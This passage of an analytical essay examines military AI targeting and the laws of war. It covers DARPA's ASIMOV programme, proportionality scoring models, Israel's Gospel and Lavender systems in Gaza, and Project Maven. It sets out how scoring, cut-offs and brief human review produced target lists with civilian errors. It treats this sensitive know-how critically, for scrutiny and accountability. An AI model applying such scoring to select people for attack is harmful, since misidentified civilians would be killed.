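In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), an essay in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz rejects the premise of these proposals. Schwarz proposes that people ask whether current practice is leading to a more violent future, instead of asking how to make instruments of violence legally compliant. Even a perfect ethical governor would not answer that question, since weapons that obey IHL could still make wars easier to start.

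### Software that can only veto

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a more modest design, which they call "minimally-just" AI. A person chooses the target and decides that the attack is lawful. The software's only role is to call off the attack if it recognises something the law clearly protects, such as a red cross, a red crescent or a fighter holding up a white flag. It does not have to weigh lives against military advantage or decide who counts as a combatant.

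A veto's errors would also do less damage than the governor's. If the software detects an emblem that is not there, the attacker loses an opportunity. If it misses a real one, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. A veto should therefore reduce civilian harm, provided people do not become less careful because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

A veto triggered by protective emblems would not protect homes and schools, which carry none, and an infrared sensor may not detect a painted cross at night. An enemy could also paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. This is illegal, but the camera would still detect a cross and the veto would block an attack. Letting an operator override the veto would make it possible to attack those trucks, but it would also let a mistaken operator attack a real ambulance.

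### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wants to measure how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves, whoever built it. In January 2024 it invited bids for its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). Contractors were to build simulators that generate scenarios of increasing "ethical difficulty", run a weapon's software through them and score the results. DARPA compared the scores to the readiness levels that engineers use to judge whether a technology is mature. It planned two phases over 24 months, the second optional.

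DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, with recipients including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX and the University of New South Wales. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. A philosopher from a rejected team mocked the idea of paying a weapons company to work out the ethics of its own weapons. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, responded to the wider doubts by saying that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

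In January 2026, DARPA's page on ASIMOV still described only the program's aims and gave no results or end date. If both phases run for their full length from the December 2024 awards, the work will finish around the end of 2026.

One contractor, the software company Kitware, received $3.9 million to lead a group that includes the University of Pennsylvania and the simulation firm Duality AI (Kitware, 2024). In May 2026, members of that group described a DARPA-funded benchmark in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). *REBAR* breaks down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 observations that a simulator can record. For example, the software must detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames where it is visible.

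Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searches for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone classified civilians, enemies and vehicles well and usually accomplished its mission. But it did badly at not marking targets when civilian bystanders were near them, even in easy scenarios, and the researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The failure is not surprising, because the conditions they list for engaging a target concern how confidently and consistently the drone has identified it, and none covers who is nearby. The drone could recognise civilians but apparently had no rule for acting on that information.

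Under this scoring method, software can get a higher score by failing a test. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which software receives as its score if it passes. When several tests count towards one attribute, the attribute takes the lowest score among those passed, and a separate confidence figure records the share passed. In a worked example with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, software that passes all three tests scores 30 with 100% confidence, while software that fails only the easiest scores 50 with 67% confidence. A buyer who sees only the score could therefore choose the worse system. The term "ethical difficulty" can also mislead. For detecting vehicles, it depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, which make the vehicles harder to see but pose no moral dilemma.

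### Proportionality as a computed score

Other researchers have tried to calculate the balance that Sharkey considers impossible to put on one scale. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that someone has already found acceptable measures of each ethical attribute and ask how to weight them. They compare two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first has a value of 15 for force protection, which stands in for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. The second has 8 and 10. If w is the weight on force protection, the total is

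w × force protection + (1 − w) × proportionality.

The first scenario ranks higher whenever w exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. Akay and colleagues derive the weights automatically in three ways. Two give w as 54% and 50%, which favours the first scenario, but the third gives 7%, which reverses the ranking. The third method compares the simulation with an expert's expectations. It gives proportionality more weight because the simulation departed further from those expectations on proportionality, not because the expert considered it more important.

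Akay and colleagues give less weight to an attribute that barely varies, so casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. That makes sense for choosing between options, but the law also requires determining whether any of them is permissible. They would leave the final choice to a commander, although they add that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire.

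Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, compute a "proportionality score" that changes over the course of a mission. They simulate an officer and an AI system planning a cyberattack that would disable air defences in a coastal city for an hour. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. Six variables describe the team:

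| Variable | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Human expertise | 0.50 |
| AI competence | 0.40 |
| Shared awareness of the situation | 0.25 |
| Human trust in the AI | 0.40 |
| Authority delegated to the AI | 0.20 |
| Human mental workload | 0.30 |

Equations link these variables to one another and to the uncertainty of the environment, which Maathuis and Cools set at 0.35. For example, the AI's authority changes at a rate of

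0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

With the starting values this comes to 0.18, so authority rises at first. For roughly 26 minutes, or 44% of the one-hour planning window, the officer and the AI learn from each other and the score stays slightly positive. Trust then collapses, the officer withdraws authority from the AI, and the score falls below zero. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the plan fails their "legal sufficiency criterion" and that the team must delay, abandon or revise it.

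The 44% measures how long the score stays positive. IHL has no test based on that duration, so the figure gives neither the probability that the attack is lawful nor the share of such attacks that would be lawful. Maathuis and Cools give no formula for the score and leave a proper collateral damage estimator to future work. In their model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls when the officer stops trusting the software. In law, the advantage comes from disabling the air defences, and the officer's opinion of the software does not change it. Maathuis and Cools also cite the fall in authority under uncertainty as a strength of the model, but they wrote that behaviour into the equations. The simulation is more useful for exploring how trust, workload and delegation might affect one another while a team plans an attack.

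### From legal text to design requirements

All these projects depend on translating broad legal terms into something a program can check, and the translation can stop short of that. In an example from DARPA's call for bids, the principle "responsible" becomes "exercise care", and then a requirement that operators and systems "exercised due care appropriate for the given operational scenario", which still leaves an engineer to decide what care is due. Diller and colleagues went much further, down to individual camera frames, but they report that the work is highly labour-intensive and requires expertise in both robotics and the field of use.

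In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose writing laws and instructions as machine-readable clauses that software evaluates each time an AI agent acts. Their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons, and each registered agent remains tied to an identified legal person. The proposal resembles Arkin's database of constraints, but its clauses also follow the law as it stands at the time of the act. Other scholars have suggested a similar approach for civilian systems, called law-following AI. Some clauses, such as a ban on firing outside a set area, would be simple to evaluate, but a clause containing the word "excessive" would raise Sharkey's hard problem again.

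A system can also answer questions about the rules correctly without being able to apply them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models with multiple-choice questions on military doctrine. Its developers want procurement officers to use it to screen commercial models, but they caution that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use, because the questions leave out enemy deception and real-time sensor uncertainty.

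*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a teaching program at the US Military Academy at West Point in which cadets decide which tasks to delegate to autonomous weapons in simulated operations. A statistical model then gives each course of action an "ethical score", which is the model's confidence that the action complies with the law of armed conflict. The model also identifies the circumstances that most affected the score, and instructors use these to discuss with the cadets whether they should have delegated the task at all.

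## Gospel and Lavender: Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Arkin's laboratory tested the ethical governor only in simulation, but Israel has used targeting software in the war in Gaza. The war began when Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Most of the debate concerns three systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures that an armed group may be using. Lavender holds information on people and, according to officers who used it, scores how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy alerts officers when a listed person appears to be at home.

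Much of the public information comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem who writes for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. His *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (2023) reported on the use of AI to generate targets, and his *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny many of Abraham's central claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

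### Gospel and the demand for targets

Israel created a targeting directorate before the war because it had been running short of targets. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts prepared a "bank" of them in advance. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that they combined drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Gospel, which the IDF first used in operations in 2021, speeds up this work. According to the IDF (2024), it merges data from separate databases and suggests physical objects that are more likely to have military links to an armed group. Another tool, Fire Factory, helps staff plan air strikes, according to the research institute IEMed (2025).

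Officers told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the target bank within days, and that many intelligence officers then came under pressure to propose a certain number of new targets each day. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said that AI had helped select many of them, but there is no public figure for how many Gospel suggested.

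Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the kinds of target that media reports attribute to Gospel, including tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that Israel reportedly attacked so that shocked civilians would put pressure on Hamas. A tunnel that fighters use can easily meet the definition of a military objective, but a home is harder to classify. If the target is the man who sleeps there, damage to the building and harm to his family count as expected civilian harm, but if staff list the house itself as the target, they need evidence that the enemy uses it for military action. Pressure on civilians is not a military advantage in the legal sense, so attacking a tower block only for that purpose would be unlawful, however accurately the software had described the building. The IDF says that its procedures require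 every object it targets to meet the legal definition of a military objective.

### How Lavender scored people

Before the war, Israel reserved the category of "human target" for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even with civilians present. Officers justified each designation by cross-checking evidence of the person's rank, address and contact details. After 7 October, Abraham reports, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. The army now had to identify tens of thousands of people instead of a few dozen, and it turned to Lavender.

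In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool is Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of known fighters and known civilians. Here the developers have a list of people they believe to be members of armed groups and a much larger population about whom they have confirmed nothing. The program finds characteristics that are more common among the listed people, then searches everyone else's data for those characteristics.

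Such a program can directly estimate only the chance that someone with a given profile is already on the list of known members. To convert this into a chance of membership, developers divide by c, the share of all members who are on the list:

P(member) = P(on the list) ÷ c.

If the list held half of all members, and people with a certain profile had a 30% chance of being on it, their chance of membership would be 60%. This calculation works only if the listed members resemble the unlisted ones, which is rarely the case in intelligence files. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were junior. Habits that help identify known commanders may not reliably identify new recruits.

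Officers told Abraham that almost everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, though the score is not necessarily a percentage probability. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation, a person's score could rise if they belonged to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or were named in Hamas files.

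None of these signals makes a person a lawful target. They are proxies, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Renato Wolf, 2025) compares them with a uniform, which is also a proxy but a very strong one when armies enforce its use. Members of armed groups in Gaza seldom wear anything that identifies them as reliably, so a system has to combine many weak signals. The value of a signal can also change quickly. On 13 October 2023 Israel told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and from then on a new address was a sign that someone had obeyed the order. It is not publicly known whether the developers adjusted the scores.

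The choice of training examples also affected who scored highly. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. Civil defence workers phone colleagues, drivers and hospitals. If the program treats that pattern as typical of a militant, it will raise the scores of other people who make similar calls for work, including some with no link to Hamas.

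### From scores to a list

Someone must choose a cut-off score before the system can nominate anyone. The Unit 8200 lecturer said that officers "rank the results and determine the threshold", and stressed that people made the final decisions. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. B. said that this was the peak and that the total changed all the time, depending on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The figure covers people marked, not people attacked or killed. The IDF denied that any such kill list existed.

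B. also said that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough high-scoring targets. The cut-off therefore depended partly on how many targets the air force wanted that day, which has no bearing on a person's legal status. When officers used a broader definition, police and civil defence staff began to appear on the list.

An invented example shows how the error rate and the cut-off affect such a list. Suppose 30,000 of 1,000,000 adults are members of an armed group. A system finds 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It lists 27,000 members and 9,700 other people, so 26% of the 36,700 people on the list are not members. The table compares this case with two variations.

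| Invented case | Members listed | Others listed | Total | Share wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system (finds 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 26% |
| More accurate system (finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.3%) | 27,000 | 2,910 | 29,910 | 10% |
| Original system with a lower cut-off (finds 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 28,500 | 19,400 | 47,900 | 41% |

To reduce the share of wrong entries to about 10% without losing members, the developers must cut wrongful flags by more than two thirds. Lowering the cut-off raises that share, and the error rate is higher among the people it adds than across the whole list. Of the 11,200 people added, only 1,500 are members, so 87% are wrongly flagged.

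The army reportedly checked Lavender's actual list once, about two weeks into the war. Abraham's sources said intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people on it and found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. If that accuracy rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly.

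With 400 people in the sample, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, but other uncertainties matter more. The check depended on the quality of the intelligence behind it, and affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, is much broader than membership of its military wing. The check also measured the list at a particular cut-off. As the table shows, such a result provides little information about the people a lower cut-off adds.

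### The 20-second review

Once the army had approved Lavender's lists, sources told Abraham, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence on a suspected junior militant or ask why the system had marked them. They only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, sometimes just long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was male, and checking dozens a day. An assessment of collateral damage still followed. There are no public records of how long reviews took across the army.

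The check could catch women listed by mistake, but not civilian men. In the first invented case, if half of the 9,700 people wrongly listed were women, it would remove 4,850 of them and reduce the share of wrong entries from 26% to 15%. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and that a strike would then kill that person and his family. Other sources described mistaken matches with militants' relatives and with residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative. One said Lavender had marked some minors.

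Kingsley found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing that person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. This supports Abraham's most important point, that some officers treated a listing as proof, but also suggests that the 20-second review was not universal.

### Finding people at home and counting who is with them

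After approving a name, officers had to find the person. Where's Daddy and similar programs tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. An officer told Abraham about adding some 1,200 names to the tracking system in one day, without orders from above, because the number of attacks had fallen.

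The programs tracked phones, which are another proxy for the people they were meant to find. People in a war zone swap, lend and lose phones, and a position estimated from phone masts is imprecise. Alerts also went out of date. A source told Abraham about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley reports a similar strike in November 2023, which killed two women but not its target, a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike.

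Errors in identity and location combine. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of listed people are members and 80% of targets are still at home when the bomb falls. If the two rates are independent, 720 of every 1,000 strikes will hit a house with a member inside. The other 280 will kill people for no military advantage, even though each stage seems fairly reliable by itself.

Staff also had to forecast civilian deaths, and often used a simple model to do so. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. It then assumed that the residents of each building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If half the neighbourhood seemed to have gone, the military counted five people in a house with ten registered residents.

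Strikes hit single houses, and an estimate that is reasonable as an average for a whole district can be wrong for any one of them. Displaced families crowd together, so a house might hold 20 people when the model estimated five. Power cuts made the estimates worse because people whose phones had died appeared to have left. Kingsley reports that, from November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong, and that Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check houses with drones. According to internal assessments, little changed for at least several weeks.

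In earlier wars, officers watched a building to see who was in it. In the Gaza war, the most careful teams still checked by hacking a target's phone to listen to the people nearby, or by tracing other residents' phones, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, they seldom had time to do this for low-ranking militants.

### Casualty ceilings

A low estimate of civilian deaths could bring a strike within an officer's authority to approve. Israeli procedures have four levels of permitted risk, with maximums of 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. These limits work much like the American casualty cut-off. They reportedly varied with the target and over time.

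| Target and period | Civilian deaths allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in earlier Gaza wars | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Militants of any rank, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | Kingsley |
| Suspected junior militants, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20, with a period at 5 | Abraham |
| Low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat, from November 2023 | Half the previous limit | Kingsley |
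| Battalion or brigade commanders | More than 100 on several occasions | Abraham |
| Ayman Nofal, commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade | About 300 | Abraham |

Kingsley also found that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. The two investigations therefore agree on the size of the limits for both junior and senior targets, but their sources differ on details and timing. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and described large numbers of strikes after that.

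B. recalled that when the limit for junior targets fell to five, attacks became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. But if a neighbourhood seemed half empty, the occupancy model counted a family of ten there as five, which was within the limit.

A separate order on 8 October allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described it as a precaution that limited the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the limit as a quota. The high command removed it on 10 October.

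Israel targeted Islamic Jihad commander Shaldan al-Najjar in two wars. In 2014 the military phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before dropping a one-ton guided bomb, which killed al-Najjar and 20 relatives, according to a surviving brother. By then, orders had made roof warnings optional and raised the permitted civilian toll. Lavender's accuracy cannot explain the difference between the two strikes, because Israel had known who al-Najjar was for years.

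Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. This was almost five times the monitoring group's count for any comparable period elsewhere since its founding a decade earlier. The figure is consistent with the reported change in the rules, but it doesn't show how many of those strikes were on targets generated by software.

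### The Israeli military's account

The IDF denies that its software selects targets. Its published description, last updated in October 2026, says that a trained human analyst must always identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian, operational and policy advice. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

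Under these rules, an analyst who receives a suggestion from Gospel must independently examine the basis for it and any other relevant information. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence on people in armed groups, and says staff regularly update and verify its contents. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that inclusion alone cannot justify a strike. In the IDF's view, both tools help analysts find relevant information and make fewer mistakes. It told The Washington Post, in remarks carried by the NZ Herald, that "these tools have minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

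On proportionality, the IDF says it must assess the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each strike individually, using all reasonably available information. Its procedures do not permit approval by category. In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it chooses munitions according to operational and humanitarian considerations, that most of those it uses are precision-guided, and that aircraft systems calculate precise release points for the rest. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians, and Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas does this. They added that the army had often chosen to attack suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

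The IDF also told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with the lecture by its own officer, who described a machine-learning tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. The IDF's description of Lavender as a database has more support. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that Israel keeps databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them called Lavender. A database can also contain scores, so the IDF and the officer may be describing the same system.

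Most of the other differences arise because the IDF describes what its regulations require, while the anonymous officers describe what they and their colleagues did under pressure, so both accounts may be accurate. When told that some units had treated a Lavender listing as confirmation, the military replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the listing alone. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently acted within the law. The military has not published records of how often superiors rejected nominations, which would be much better evidence than either account.

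Israel has continued to build such systems. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the military's data unit Matzpen, describes pilots, ships, soldiers and headquarters working from the same data during the 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon. Sharing data avoids conflicting lists, but it also spreads any wrong entry to everyone.

### Membership, accuracy and the ceiling

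The question of whether Lavender was lawful, often raised in public debate, combines three separate issues. One is whether membership of an armed group is enough to make someone a lawful target. The IDF holds that members of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, as are people who directly participate in hostilities. Many states agree. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC takes the narrower view that members lose protection throughout their membership only if their continuing role is to take a direct part in fighting. On that view, a cook or bookkeeper in the military wing remains a civilian.

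People decided which groups were lawful targets when they ordered attacks on every member of the military wing, and Wolf finds no sign that Lavender had a substantial role in that decision. But Lavender's training data and cut-off determined who counted as a member in practice. An order that covers only the military wing gives civilian police little protection if the developers used other police officers as examples of militants.

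The law does not specify how accurate the classification had to be. Software produced the scores, and people chose the cut-off and decided that 90% accuracy in a sample was good enough. A source who defended this choice told Abraham that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant, so one had to accept the margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human analysts also make mistakes, and Wolf notes that AI does not necessarily produce more false positives than they do. Nobody has published an error rate for the older manual process, so it is impossible to tell which was more accurate per person examined.

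A longer list can endanger more people by mistake even with a lower error rate. If the old method had been wrong about 20% of a list of 50 commanders, it would have endangered ten people by mistake, compared with 3,700 on a list of 37,000 with a 10% error rate. Human Rights Watch objects more fundamentally that positive-unlabelled learning is inadequate for identifying lawful targets and creates a presumption that people may be attacked, although the law presumes that they are civilians. This objection is strongest when applied to individuals, because the law requires an attacker to consider the doubt about each person. A list that is 90% accurate overall can include one person who is almost certainly a fighter and another who is about as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

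The casualty ceiling would raise problems even if every name on the list were correct. People set the ceiling by order, and software then estimated whether a strike would fall below it. Like the American cut-off, a ceiling of 20 is not unlawful in itself if commanders still weigh each case. Abraham's sources said commanders did not do this for junior militants, and applied the same number whatever the target's rank, age or importance. If so, the ceiling replaced the proportionality assessment the law requires. The IDF says commanders did assess each case individually. An American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said the American limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

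### Whether the review counts as verification

Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian: deciding who is a lawful target, choosing a method and features for classification, classifying each person, and finding the right person at the right place. Otherwise an army could carefully decide which groups to attack and then identify their members carelessly without breaking the law. The IDF's reply that people verify targets later is therefore relevant, but later checks do not excuse a poor choice of training data or cut-off.

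Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the time or staff it takes or the targets missed because of it. Wolf treats checking that a target is male as a real precaution, because a person checks a feature that the software has not used. Whether this check was enough depends on what else officers could have done.

Reviewing the reported 37,000 people at the reported 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could complete in just over six days, though suitable Arabic speakers were in demand elsewhere. Ten minutes would not be enough for a full investigation, but it might be enough to check whether the person using the phone was the person on the list. B. described mismatches between the two as the source of most mistakes.

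The case for haste was strongest in the first days, when Israel was fighting inside its own territory and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. It was weaker two weeks later, when the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, and weaker still when the target was a junior militant asleep at home. The army could also have attacked fewer people and checked each more carefully. If officers relied on the 20-second check as Abraham's sources describe, it is very hard to see how they did everything feasible to verify their targets. Units that waited to hear a suspect discuss a military role can much more plausibly claim to have done so.

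Several other precautions would have taken little time per target. Officers could have remeasured the error rate whenever they lowered the cut-off, and confirmed a target's location shortly before the strike. Wolf adds that commanders need to know the false-positive rate before they can judge which further precautions are worth taking. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had been killed. Sources told Abraham that the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time, so officers often did not know how many civilians had died or whether the target had been killed.

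## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects, so that analysts would not have to watch it themselves. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, is now the main American targeting platform. It gathers intelligence on a single map, suggests ways to attack targets and passes requests for approval up the chain of command. Much of the public information about it comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who conducted hundreds of interviews for a 2026 book on the project.

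### From drone video to a targeting platform

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded so much video that analysts never watched some of it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017 after a demonstration in which software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel, ran the project until late 2021.

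Robert Work wanted software in the field by the end of 2017, and Cukor's team chose Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team already knew a commander there and that a failure would cause less trouble there than elsewhere. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked so much that the analysts soon stopped using it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that early models labelled clouds as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees as people.

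The team then sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the analysts and persuade them to try again. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, as Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir later built the platform. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson explains that Cukor wanted a map on which an operator could click a white dot and get coordinates to attack. The army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed 267 to Ukraine. American officers called these targets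 "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States had entered the war.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Every American combatant command was using it by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

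### One target, step by step

Suppose an enemy missile launcher stands beside a farmhouse where a family lives. The Maven Smart System takes in drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals from the area. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Nobody applies a legal test at this stage, but the choice of sources limits the information available for every later test. If no sensor has recorded the family, the officers looking at the system's map won't know about them.

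Computer-vision models then find the launcher in the images and put a yellow box around it. The label on the box stands in for a judgment about whether the object contributes to military action, which is part of the definition of a military objective. This works fairly well for launchers, because civilians do not own them. It works much less well for pickup trucks or ordinary buildings, whose status depends on how people are using them. An analyst is supposed to confirm or reject each label. One officer said "Accept. Accept. Accept." when describing to Manson how this went in practice.

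Once someone nominates the launcher, it appears with its coordinates on a shared map and on a board with a column for each stage of the process. Staff can also bring in targets from existing intelligence, which may be out of date, as it reportedly was before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They then filter the nominations down to what *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) calls "lawful valid targets". This filtering is the main test of distinction. None of the six basic capabilities CSIS lists for the platform is a legal check, although Air Force Times reports that the language model Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes inside it. Analysts, lawyers and commanders still make the judgement itself under the ordinary American procedure.

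Next, an algorithm ranks the aircraft, artillery and other units that could attack. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A lower-ranked option may better meet the duty to minimise civilian harm. If the nearest aircraft carries a large bomb and a more distant one carries a small bomb, an officer has to notice that the more distant aircraft might spare the farmhouse. The platform shows where civilians live in the region, but a ranking by time, distance and fuel does not account for them. To judge proportionality, a commander must still weigh a collateral damage estimate against the value of destroying the launcher.

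The platform sends the request up the chain of command, and a commander with authority under the rules of engagement approves or rejects it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process in March 2026 and summed it up as "Left click, right click, left click", according to *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*. The clicks can show that an authorised person approved the request, but not what that person considered or for how long.

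After the strike, operators watch the result through the same sensors, and analysts store their damage assessments on the platform. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the platform can review these assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. Overhead sensors would show the wrecked launcher but not anyone buried under the farmhouse, so the platform may produce a new list before anyone knows who died.

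### How accurate the software is

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures describe an older version of the software and do not separate missed objects from false detections. They also compare the software with people, although the army uses the two together.

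According to Manson's book, long after the Pentagon first used Maven in support of Ukraine, the software still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. If the area held 50 real tanks and the software found them all, analysts would have to reject about 95% of its detections.

Accuracy also depends on the surroundings. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks without turrets caused errors. Developers can correct some of these problems quickly. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The 18th Airborne Corps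 and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing. These short cycles help them fix faults, but an accuracy test or legal review may soon describe a version nobody uses any more.

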